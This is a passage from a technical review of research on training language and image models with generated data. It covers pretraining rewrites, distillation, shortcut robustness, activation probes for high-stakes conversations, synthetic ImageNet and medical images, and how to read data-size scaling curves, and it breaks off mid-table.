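The largest such study is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), in which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to generate three kinds of text from unfiltered web pages: rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, rewrites as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. They then measured the trained models' loss on a set of Wikipedia articles and on 14 sources from the Pile, a 2020 text collection. These sources include court opinions, medical abstracts, novels and film subtitles,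 and all of them predate the generation pipeline.

Students trained only on rewrites did no better than students trained only on web pages, and students trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. Students trained on mixtures did much better. With one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages, a student reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Loss falls slowly as data grows, so a large speedup can correspond to a small improvement in loss for the same number of tokens.

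Models trained on a mixture that was one-third textbooks overtook those trained on plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while models trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was consistently about 30%, close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues reached with their scaling law.

The examples of generated text help explain why the students needed web pages as well. One source page advertises a cooling unit for a 1980s Porsche. The question-and-answer version asks for the cooling area of the original part and gives the answer as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". Another page led the generator to plan a ten-chapter textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training.

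Kang and colleagues also asked whether rewrites help because they resemble the test sets. Judging by word frequencies, that isn't why they help. The unfiltered web text was closest to the test sets and had the widest vocabulary, but the mixtures still did better. The loss was high on tokens that were common in the test sets and rare in training, such as double line breaks and some Danish and Turkish words. No single training set covered all of these tokens.

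Unfiltered web pages are a weak baseline, though. Rewriting an untidy shop page into clean prose has some of the same benefit as good filtering, and Roberts and colleagues found that rewrites helped less with DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave each student model only 5% to 15% of the text it would ideally train on, taken from DCLM. They did this to simulate a future in which developers have run out of new human text. Their method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train a small generator to paraphrase and reformat the same documents. They reward the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that should help the student at its current stage. When the student stops improving, they update the generator and have it write more.

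For a student with 1.1 billion parameters and 2.2 billion tokens of real text, they measured the loss on held-out DCLM pages and on two other corpora, C4 (web pages) and the Pile:

| Held-out text | Student that reread the real text | SynPro student | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, the source of the training data | 2.855 | 2.771 | 0.084 |
| C4 | 3.359 | 3.242 | 0.117 |
| The Pile | 2.923 | 2.772 | 0.151 |

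The reduction is larger on the two outside corpora than on the text the generator worked from. Claims of out-of-distribution generalisation need this kind of evidence, and papers rarely report both measurements together. Part of the result may reflect a weak baseline, since the other student was trained on the same 2.2 billion tokens about 18 times and may have become too specialised in them.

Yu and Xiong also trained a student on fresh DCLM text, as if there were no shortage. On the average of nine multiple-choice benchmarks, the rereading student scored 51.7%, the student with fresh text 55.6%, and the SynPro student 55.8%, so the generated text made up for the missing real text, at least on these tests. A smaller student, with 400 million parameters, scored 46.8% with rereading and 50.3% with the usual generator. It still scored 49.8% when the generator was an instruction-tuned model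 with the student's own architecture, trained only on the same scarce text, so outside knowledge can't explain much of the gain.

The benchmark scores are a slightly less independent test than the losses, because the reward uses FLAN, a collection of question-and-answer tasks, to estimate which text would help the student. Yu and Xiong say that FLAN doesn't overlap with the evaluation, but using it pushes the generator towards text useful for answering questions, which is what the nine benchmarks test.

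### Format, and what rewrites leave out

An average can also hide losses on individual tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro student scored 49.2%, compared with 52.6% for the student trained on fresh text. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the SynPro student did no better than the one trained repeatedly on the real text.

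Niklaus and colleagues found drops in score on the same two benchmarks with a different pipeline. They trained students of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half real and half rewritten, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web corpus they tried, DCLM, scored 13.8. Only one of eight prompts from earlier work clearly beat that, and it produces varied question-and-answer pairs. Four new prompts all did, scoring 15.3 for mathematical word problems, 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for FAQs and 14.3 for tutorials. With a better generator and more source text, their final table dataset reached 17.2.

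The gains were very uneven. Text in table form improved the score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by 18.7 points over DCLM, while the score on HellaSwag fell from 9.3 to 7.7. The table prompt tells the generator to follow each table with a question and its answer, and SQuAD asks questions about a passage. SQuAD is an outside test because other people wrote it, but the generated data gave the student a lot of practice in its format. SQuAD alone would raise a simple average of 12 benchmarks by about 1.6 points.

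Mixing in real text helped with all four formats. Models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, below DCLM, while those also trained on real web pages scored 14.3. Most of the difference came from HellaSwag, PIQA and a similar test, WinoGrande. Niklaus and colleagues think rewriting loses some of the variety of ordinary web text, which models need for these benchmarks.

### Better generators didn't reliably make better data

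One would expect a stronger generator to produce a stronger student. In all three of the studies that tested this, it often didn't.

Kang and colleagues had Llama-3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites were consistently more useful than the 3-billion-parameter model's. The 70-billion-parameter model's question-and-answer rewrites were about as good as the 8-billion-parameter model's, but its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar plateau with Google's Gemma 3 models. Models trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter version scored 15.3, and those trained on text from the 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.8.

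Niklaus and colleagues also compared two generators of similar size by reading 1,000 of each model's word problems. Qwen3-1.7B followed the instructions perfectly and always wrote both a problem and a solution. SmolLM2-1.7B gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but student models learned more from its text. The researchers attribute this to repetition in Qwen's text, where 115 of the sampled problems began with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks and differs from Qwen in other ways.

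In the AllSpark Team's experiment, the student of the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, roughly tied for last on CL-bench. Kimi-K3 scored 27.0% and its student 19.7%, while Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9% and its student 22.8%. The student of GLM-5.2, the weakest teacher, scored only 0.1 points higher than Kimi-K3's student, a difference of about two tasks.

The team's explanation is that the student copies how long its teacher reasons but not how well. Kimi-K3 reasons briefly, with a median trace of 3,764 tokens on CL-bench, and its student's median was 4,109. Qwen3.8-2.4T's median was 7,850 and its student's was 7,626. One CL-bench task asks the model to play Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who is helping to install a doorbell and brushes off personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at home. Both teachers solved the task. Kimi's student reasoned for 155 tokens, dealt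 with the screw and missed that the question was personal. Qwen's student reasoned for 408 tokens, going through the rules, noticed that the question was personal and answered gruffly.

The reinforcement-learning runs partly support this explanation. Ordinary training lengthened the median trace from 7,626 tokens to 10,481 and raised the score from 22.8% to 24.6%. A penalty for long reasoning cut the median to 4,012 tokens and the score to 20.9%. But a third version, with a different reward, lengthened the median to 14,398 tokens without raising the score, so length alone isn't enough. The best teacher also belongs to the same model family as the student, and in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments a student learned most from text generated by itself and related models. The AllSpark experiment can't separate the effect of trace length from that of model family.

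### Does generated data deepen a known weakness?

A test can also be outside the training data because someone designed it to expose a shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied a well-known shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on MultiNLI, the standard dataset, tend to answer yes when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This usually works on MultiNLI but fails on pairs such as "The museum thanked the school" and "The school thanked the museum". HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy, Pavlick and Tal Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), consists of pairs designed to catch such shortcuts.

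Zhang and Pavlick expected generated data to strengthen the shortcut, making a student better on MultiNLI but worse on HANS. Their generator was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to write MultiNLI examples. The students were also copies of Llama-2-7B, first trained on between zero and 391,722 real examples. Each student then trained on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 more examples, which were either real, generated, or generated and then selected so that the shortcut always gave the right answer.

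On MultiNLI, students that had seen little real data improved about as much with generated examples as with real ones, provided there were enough of them. Students that had already seen plenty of real data hardly changed with either. On HANS, the expected pattern appeared clearly only for students that had begun with 20,000 real examples, one of the six starting points. In most settings, real examples raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than generated ones did. With the deliberately biased data, accuracy dropped towards zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, so the experiment could have detected a strong effect.

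The makeup of the generated examples helps to explain the weak result. Pairs in which the second sentence reuses only words from the first were more than twice as common in the generated data as in MultiNLI, but the shortcut gave the right answer for a similar share of them, 92% compared with 90% in MultiNLI. A student model would therefore learn much the same thing from such pairs in either dataset.

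Zhang and Pavlick's study was published at a workshop for negative results and covers one model and one task. It is still useful evidence against the assumption that generated data must amplify a model's flaws, though it doesn't show that such data fixes them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, adding examples built like those in HANS to the training set did help. The researchers also withheld some kinds of example from training and tested on those, to check that models hadn't just memorised the templates. The added data also improved scores on a separate test, modestly for long examples and dramatically for short ones.

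### Synthetic conversations and real ones

AI safety researchers have a particular reason to want this kind of transfer, because real examples of dangerous behaviour can be scarce. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a student far smaller than a language model. It was an activation probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the internal numbers (activations) a language model computes as it processes a text. They used Llama-3.3-70B's activations to classify whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, for example because the user wants urgent medical advice. Since the language model computes the activations anyway, the probe takes about a millionth of the compute needed to prompt another medium-sized model.

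The training data came from GPT-4o. It wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message for each, varying the language, tone and length. After filtering, about 8,000 messages remained. The researchers tested the probe on six datasets from elsewhere, including doctors' dictated reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. (One of the six, about the use of software tools, is itself synthetic, but comes from a different pipeline.)

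The probe's average AUROC was 0.916. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen high-stakes text above a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, though the largest prompted models did better. The result looks weaker when false alarms must be rare. When at most 1% of low-stakes conversations could trigger an alarm, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

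The test is only partly independent of the training data, because GPT-4o generated the training set and also labelled the test texts, which came from outside sources. The probe may therefore have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this. They checked samples by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78%). However, they dropped every test item that GPT-4o had rated as ambiguous, so the test contains fewer hard cases than a real stream of conversations would.

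The researchers also used samples from four of the datasets while developing the method, so the other two are a cleaner test. In those two, the probe beat every language model except Llama-3.3-70B on the provocative prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on the mental health posts. The researchers don't know why.

The training data also contained shortcuts. A classifier that only counts words could label 88.9% of it correctly, even though the researchers had tried to remove giveaway words. A similar classifier did far worse than the probe on the outside tests, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But the probe still flagged a harmless question about leaving through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

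Fine-tuning the probe on just 32 texts from the target dataset noticeably improved its performance, and with more texts it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained first on the synthetic data beat one trained only on the real texts, even when both had 256 real texts, although the advantage shrank as the number of real texts grew.

### What separates the gains from the null results

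The results differ largely because the researchers compared generated data with different baselines. The AllSpark Team compared their student with the same model before fine-tuning, which shows that the data helped but not that it beat an equal number of human-written examples. Yu and Xiong's student clearly outperformed one trained again on old text, but only matched one trained on new text. Zhang and Pavlick found no advantage for generated data over an equal number of real labelled examples. Generated data should therefore help developers more when they can't collect more real data.

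The gains also depend on which skills the data exercises. Students improved most at answering questions about a given text, which the documents, tables and question-and-answer rewrites had them practise. They improved little or got worse at recalling facts and at guessing how an everyday scene continues. A large gain on a single outside test therefore doesn't show that the student has become better in general.

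The generator's weaknesses also matter. Zhang and Pavlick's generator and students were copies of one model and had learned the task from the same dataset, so the generated examples contained little to correct the habit of relying on shared words. The examples modelled on HANS could correct it because people who already knew about the weakness designed them.

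## Do image models trained on generated images do better on real ones?

Images allow a cleaner test than text. People use image classifiers on photographs and scans, and large labelled sets of both exist, so researchers can train a student entirely on generated images and test it on real ones.

Most of this research uses ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 validation photographs for testing. Both sets come from the same collection effort, so a test on real photographs isn't always an out-of-distribution test. If a generator has learned to imitate the training photographs, a model trained on its images can do well on the validation set without being tested on anything very unfamiliar.

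Developers train image models on generated images alone, add generated images to real ones, or use them to cover conditions that the real images lack.

### Generated images alone

A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labels 73.1% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly when trained on real photographs with a fixed recipe. When it is trained on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the late 2010s, its accuracy is 42.7%. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, raised this to 69.2% with diffusion-generated images, which made generated images look like a near substitute for real ones.

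The researchers generated the images with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, which they had fine-tuned on the ImageNet training photographs. Without fine-tuning, a prompt can produce the wrong kind of image. For instance, ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the prompt "crane" could produce either. The researchers also chose Imagen's settings using scores on the validation set, which probably inflates the result slightly.

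Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, used three image generators, none fine-tuned on ImageNet, to make 54 synthetic versions of ImageNet with 1.3 million images each. They trained the same kind of student model on each version. The students' accuracy on the real ImageNet validation set ranged from 26.1% to 61.5%.

Much of that range came from the prompts and the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. A high setting gives pictures that are easy to recognise but look alike. The best prompts were captions that another model had written for ImageNet's training photographs, so this method still relied on real images.

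Training on more generated images helped, but less than training on more real photographs did. Fan and colleagues fitted the student's loss L to a power law, L ∝ 1/Dᵏ, where D is the number of training images and a larger k means loss falls faster. For generated images, the law held until D reached about 4 million, and k was smaller than for real photographs. It was smaller mainly because the generators couldn't render some categories properly. All three did badly on night snakes and tape players, for example. On a few categories, such as bighorn sheep, generated images overtook real ones as training data.

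*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that image models did worse on real photographs when their training pictures came from newer generators. Choosing which pictures to generate seems to help more than using a newer generator. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates difficult pictures while the model trains. It reached higher ImageNet accuracy than earlier methods with far fewer images.

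Medical imaging shows a similar shortfall. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies that trained diagnostic models on generated scans. Some of these models do segmentation, which means marking the exact pixels that belong to a tumour or an organ. The usual score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (pixels marked by both) / (pixels marked by the student + pixels marked by the expert)

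If a radiologist marks 100 pixels, the student marks 120, and they share 88, the Dice score is 2 × 88 / (100 + 120), or 0.80. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. Students trained only on generated scans had a median Dice score 10.2% lower than students trained on real ones. This is a relative drop, so 0.80 would fall to about 0.72.

*Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* (2025) is one exception. It trained classifiers to recognise types of leukaemia from microscope images, replacing the real training images with generated ones 10% at a time until none were left. Accuracy on real patients stayed stable throughout. The generator must have learned from real images, however, so this result shows that generated images can replace real ones in training the classifier, but not that a laboratory can do without real images altogether.

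### Generated images added to real ones

Adding generated images to real ones works better. When Azizi and colleagues added 1.2 million generated images to the real training set, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. (The 76.4% for real images alone is higher than the 73.1% above because they used a better training recipe.) Accuracy improved by 0.3 to 1.8 points in all twelve combinations of student model and image size they tested. Mixing images from earlier generators with real ones had mostly made students worse.

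The gain then shrank as the share of generated pictures grew. It fell to 1.1 points with twice as many generated pictures as real ones and disappeared with four times as many. With nine times as many, the student was 2.7 points less accurate than with real photographs alone. At the very low resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, however, accuracy was still rising at the largest dataset size.

The gains also depend on which photographs receive a generated variant. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) describes a method that picks about 65% of the ImageNet photographs early in training and generates variants of only those. This gave larger gains than generating variants of every photograph and took less compute.

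Fan and colleagues tried adding generated images to a different kind of student, CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions. They gave each caption both its real image and a generated one, and the student saw one of the two at random each time. Here are the average scores on 15 recognition tasks:

| Number of captions | Real images only | Generated images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 | 7.9 | 16.5 |
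| 8 million | 41.5 | 27.4 | 45.6 |
| 128 million | 62.3 | 42.9 | 63.4 |
| 371 million | 65.7 | 48.8 | 66.1 |

Generated images helped a lot when real images were scarce and hardly at all when they were plentiful. This agrees with the results on text, where generated data was most useful to developers who couldn't collect more real data.

Gains in the medical review were similar in size. Adding generated scans to real ones raised median accuracy by 4.3%, which would take a classifier from 80% to about 83.4%. The median Dice score for segmentation rose by only 1.2%, possibly because a generated scan is only useful for that task if its label fits the tumour's outline exactly.

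These medians are rough because the reviewers gave every comparison equal weight regardless of study size, and a study that tested several models or datasets could count several times. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample sizes or measures of uncertainty needed for a proper pooled estimate. The reviewers rated only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) as having a low risk of bias, and that rating is uncertain because the two raters initially agreed on only 55% of their judgements.

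One of their concerns was whether the data used to generate images was kept separate from the data used to test the student. If a generator trains on scans from patients who are also in the test set, it can pass on information about them, and the student's score will be too high. The review also covered only published, peer-reviewed articles, and studies in which generated scans didn't help may be less likely to be published.

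### Would more real images have done better?

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, asked what a generator adds to the images it learned from. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned images from the web. Earlier research had found that a model trained on Stable Diffusion's images could beat one trained on all of LAION-2B, which is surprising because Stable Diffusion itself learned from that collection.

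However, the students' training images differed in relevance as well as in whether they were real or generated. The generated images were chosen for the task, while LAION-2B contains images of all kinds. Geng and colleagues therefore added a control by searching LAION-2B for images relevant to the task and training on those. If generated images still give better results, the generator has added something useful, but if they give worse results, the earlier advantage probably came from picking relevant images.

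For each task, they searched for captions that contained a category name or for images that a CLIP model scored as similar to it. They removed images that duplicated test images and kept the 30% that best matched their labels. They applied the same filter to the generated images. They then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on each set separately. That model had already been trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images weren't new to it either.

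The retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on all five tasks. The clearest case was a test of recognising aircraft models:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

It took 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 retrieved ones. The first three rows alone would show a respectable result and a rising curve. On ImageNet, generated pictures sometimes made the student worse, while retrieved ones improved it.

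The generated aircraft looked like aircraft but often had the wrong details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion frequently got the engines or wheels wrong. To separate the effect of such mistakes from that of blur and other artifacts, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. Training on these photographs lowered accuracy on aircraft even when little noise was added, so the artifacts do harm. But the treated photographs were still much better training data than images generated from scratch, so the content of the images must matter too.

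Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. Generated images had seemed to complement real ones in Azizi and colleagues' experiment, but they didn't here, perhaps because the student already had plenty of relevant real images.

Retrieving real images isn't always possible. The search of 2 billion images found only 139,000 usable images of aircraft, while a generator can keep producing more. Most companies keep their generators' training data private, as do hospitals. Geng and colleagues mention a medical study in which Stable Diffusion, adapted with real medical images, produced better training data than a search of LAION did. Their own tests covered only generators from the Stable Diffusion 1 series and measured accuracy but not robustness.

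The control helps interpret one of the strongest recent results in favour of generated images. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors, which find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. They started with 32 to 512 real images and generated ten new ones for each. In one version, they gave the generator a caption of the real image. In another, they also gave it the outlines of the objects, so that the new image kept the same layout.

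When the captions and outlines came from the same few real images that the detector trained on, captions alone usually worked better than captions plus outlines. When they came from a larger pool of real images, captions plus outlines worked much better, improving the detection score by 34% on average and by as much as 177% over real data alone. Gains were largest for the hardest objects to detect.

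But the detector trained on real data never saw that larger pool. The generated pictures carried over the layouts of extra real images, and part of the improvement must come from those layouts. The experiment used the pool to simulate a future method that could invent realistic layouts by itself. The obvious alternative for someone who has the pool today is to label those images and train on them directly, which the experiment didn't test.

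In one ImageNet test, the score of Trabucco and colleagues' detector was still rising at ten generated images per real one, whereas Azizi and colleagues' student model had got worse at a much lower ratio. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because Trabucco and colleagues kept half of each training batch real however many images they generated, while nine in ten training images in Azizi and colleagues' largest set were generated.

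### When the test images look different

Most of these gains were measured on tests that resemble the real training images, so they don't show whether the students also became more robust. For example, a classifier trained on scans from hospital A might get 85% right there but only 70% at hospital B, which uses a different scanner. After its developers add generated scans, it scores 88% at A and 73% at B. Patients at B benefit, but the 15-point gap remains. If more real scans from A would also have raised both scores by three points, the classifier has no extra effective robustness. A generator trained only on scans from A has little basis for imitating B's scanner.

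A gain in robustness would look more like 85% at A and 78% at B. Generated images could produce such a gain if they covered some of the conditions at B.

Fan and colleagues' tests on altered versions of ImageNet give the best evidence that this can happen. Each column in this table is a student trained on 1 million or 64 million images. The generated ones all come from Stable Diffusion, with prompts based either on captions of ImageNet photographs or on 80 general templates. (Scores are comparable along each row but not between rows, since two of the tests cover only 200 categories.)

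| Test set | 1M real photographs | 1M generated, captions | 1M generated, templates | 64M generated, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2: new photographs | 66.7 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 15.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet-R: art, cartoons, paintings | 40.3 | 35.7 | 52.9 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 29.4 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 44.7 |

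ImageNet-V2 was collected with a protocol similar to ImageNet's, according to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), so it is the mildest shift of the four. Students trained on generated images did far worse on it than students trained on real photographs, and also did worse on ImageNet-A. With the general templates, they did better on art and sketches, even with the same number of images. Training on all 1.3 million real photographs raised the ImageNet-R score only to 42.2.

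The prompts explain much of this. The 80 templates, which OpenAI wrote for CLIP, include "a sketch of a", "a painting of a" and "a cartoon". When the prompts were based on captions of photographs instead, a student trained on 1 million generated pictures did worse on all four tests than the student trained on real photographs. So the art and sketches were out of distribution relative to ImageNet photographs, but much less so relative to pictures generated from the templates.

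This is useful to anyone who needs to recognise cartoons and has only photographs. However, it depends on someone knowing which kind of image is missing and on the generator being able to draw it, so it is weak evidence that generated images make a student robust to changes nobody planned for. The scores on ImageNet-A, which consists of real photographs that are difficult for less obvious reasons, are evidence against such robustness.

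Image models can improve on unusual images without losing much on ordinary ones if they train on both kinds. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of pictures that a generator alters by varying degrees, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of these pictures and ImageNet photographs. The model improved on a shifted set of real images, with no significant loss on ImageNet. The researchers compared it with the original model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the generated pictures from that of further training with ordinary distortions such as blur or colour changes.

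Tests at new hospitals are harder to find. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025) reports that adding generated scans improved generalisation in a model that spots signs of cancer in bone scans. The model was trained using 181 real scans from one small centre and tested on four outside groups of patients. This is the right kind of test, but the model trained on real scans alone was a very weak baseline. Its AUROC was 0.44 on scans from its own centre, worse than guessing, and between 0.49 and 0.63 on the outside groups. It did no worse on the outside groups than at its own centre, so there was no drop in performance for the generated scans to fix. The model lacked enough data to learn the task at all. The natural control would be to add an equal number of real scans from another hospital, but privacy rules often make these difficult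 to get.

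## What does a data-size curve show, and what does it hide?

In Geng and colleagues' aircraft results, accuracy rises with the number of generated pictures, so a plot showing only those results would look good. Papers on language models include similar plots, and often present them as evidence that more data would help and that the student model is generalising. A rising curve is some evidence that more data would help, though weaker than it looks. The shape of the curve can't show whether the student is generalising, because that depends on the test.

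### How researchers draw one

To make a data-size curve, a team shuffles its finished dataset and draws training sets of increasing size from it, usually nested so that each set contains the smaller ones. It then trains a fresh copy of the student on each set with the same recipe and scores every copy on the same test. Nesting removes some noise because neighbouring sets differ only by the added examples.

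Sorting the data by length or quality before dividing it into subsets, instead of shuffling it, would change the shape of the curve even though the examples are the same. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that students trained on the shortest examples improved faster than students trained on random ones. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning and "RL" is reinforcement learning.)

### The formulas people fit

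Once the points are on the page, researchers often fit a formula to them so that they can extrapolate. The traditional choice is a power law with a floor:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

The formula L(D) = E + B/D^β adds a floor, E, to the data term from the scaling law for rewrites, and L(D) can now be an error rate as well as a loss. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data of this kind. The rest, B/D^β, is the reducible error, which shrinks faster with more data when β is larger. Halving it takes four times as much data if β is 0.5 and nearly eight times as much if β is 0.34.

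This formula suits a model that starts from nothing, since it predicts infinite error at D = 0. A pretrained student can already do something before fine-tuning starts. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, therefore added a term to the denominator:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

Lin and colleagues call D_l the pre-learned data size. With no fine-tuning data, the student's error is B/D_l + E. The reducible error halves once D^β equals D_l, so a student with a large D_l needs a lot of fine-tuning data before its error falls much. They call the flat stretch at the start of such a curve the pre-power phase. A flat start therefore doesn't prove the data useless, because the student may already have known a lot.

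*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the rectified law to generated mathematics problems. Its pipeline, SynthLLM, picked about 520,000 mathematical pages from a web corpus. One model wrote questions from the pages and another answered them, and nobody checked the answers. The team then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on seven subsets ranging from 100,000 to 7.4 million examples, each about twice the size of the last, and measured the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of hard school mathematics.

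The rectified law fitted well. For the two larger students, a curve fitted to smaller datasets closely predicted the accuracy reached with the full 7.4 million examples, which was 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3% for the 8-billion one. The plain power law, tried on the 3-billion-parameter model, did not follow the data points and predicted the results at larger sizes badly.

This is decent evidence that the curve continues smoothly a little past the fitted points. The paper's best-known finding, that gains fade beyond about 300 billion tokens, relies on a much longer extrapolation. The largest training dataset had 4.5 billion tokens, so the predicted plateau is at about 67 times that size. Reaching it with the same web pages and examples of the same length would take about 950 questions per page, compared with about 14 in the real dataset.

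The extrapolated curves also show the smaller student overtaking the larger one. At one trillion tokens they give the 3-billion-parameter student 83.1% and the 8-billion one 82.6%, and at four trillion the smaller student leads by 1.2 points. At the largest data size anyone tested, the larger student was 11 points ahead. A smaller model could in principle overtake a larger one on the same data, but it's more likely that the fitted floors are wrong, because the floor is the hardest constant to estimate from a curve that hasn't flattened yet.

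### One curve, worked through

The AllSpark Team's curve is a good example because it is small and its test comes from outside the pipeline. The team trained a student on each nested subset of its document questions and scored it on CL-bench. The next part explains the calculations in the last two columns of this table.

| Training examples | CL-bench score (%) | Optimiser steps | Distinct source documents (estimate) |
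|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 9 | 99 |
| 300 | between 16.0 and 20.2 | 28 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 | 94 | 910 |
| 3,000 | between 20.2 and 22.8 | 281 | 2,230 |
| 9,625 | 22.8 | 902 | 3,515 |

The score rises at every step, so the team are right that the curve shows no saturation within the range they tested. But the gain per example shrinks as the dataset grows. The first 100 examples added 2.3 points, the next 900 added 4.2, and the last 8,625 added 2.6. On CL-bench's 1,899 tasks, the first 100 examples added about 44 solved tasks, or one for every two or three examples. The last 8,625 added about 49, or one for every 175.

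Returns on the AllSpark curve shrank the whole way, but the curve hadn't saturated. The rise looks steadier than it is because such figures usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each tenfold increase in examples takes up the same width. As Guo and colleagues point out, a steady climb on a logarithmic axis means that each additional example adds less. The AllSpark curve gained 4.2 points between 100 and 1,000 examples, then rose at about 2.6 points per tenfold increase. If that rate held, another 2.6 points would take roughly 87,000 new examples.

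These differences need to be compared with the noise. A score p on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which at 22.8% on 1,899 tasks is just under one percentage point. The rise of 9.1 points over the whole curve is far too large to be chance. The last rise, of 2.6 points, is about twice the standard error of a difference between two such scores (1.3 points), so it's probably real, but its true size could easily be one point or four. The apparent slowdown, from a rise of 4.2 points to one of 2.6, is only 1.6 points, which is less than its standard error of about 2.2, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the line bends on a logarithmic axis.

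Every student answered the same tasks, so differences between students are more reliable than this calculation implies. However, the 1,899 tasks belong to only 500 contexts, and tasks that share a document tend to be solved or failed together, which makes every score less reliable.

Training also adds randomness, for instance through the order of the examples. The AllSpark Team give a single score at each size, with no spread over repeated runs. Guo and colleagues, using a different benchmark, trained each student three times and got standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.4 points. Variation at the upper end of that range would matter here.

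The four exact scores in the table are consistent with very different ceilings. The rectified law has four constants, so it can pass through all four points, and that fit puts the highest score the student could ever reach at about 23.6%, which would mean the student has little left to gain. A curve with the ceiling fixed at 40% starts at 13.7% and misses each of the other three scores by at most 0.8 points, less than one standard error. With ten times the data, the low-ceiling curve predicts 23.4% and the high-ceiling curve 28.3%, so a team deciding whether to generate another 90,000 examples can't tell from these scores which prediction is right.

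### What else grew along the axis

The horizontal axis shows the number of examples, but several other quantities grow with it, most importantly the amount of training. Each optimiser step updates the student's parameters using a small batch of examples. The AllSpark Team trained for three passes (epochs) over each subset in batches of 32, so the student with 100 examples got about nine steps and the student with the full pool got about 900. Some of the rise in the curve might come from taking 100 times as many steps, regardless of what the examples were.

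Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran an experiment that separates the two. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with worked solutions by a larger Qwen model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They fixed the number of updates at 640 and varied how the student spent them:

| Training schedule | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) |
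|---|---|---|---|
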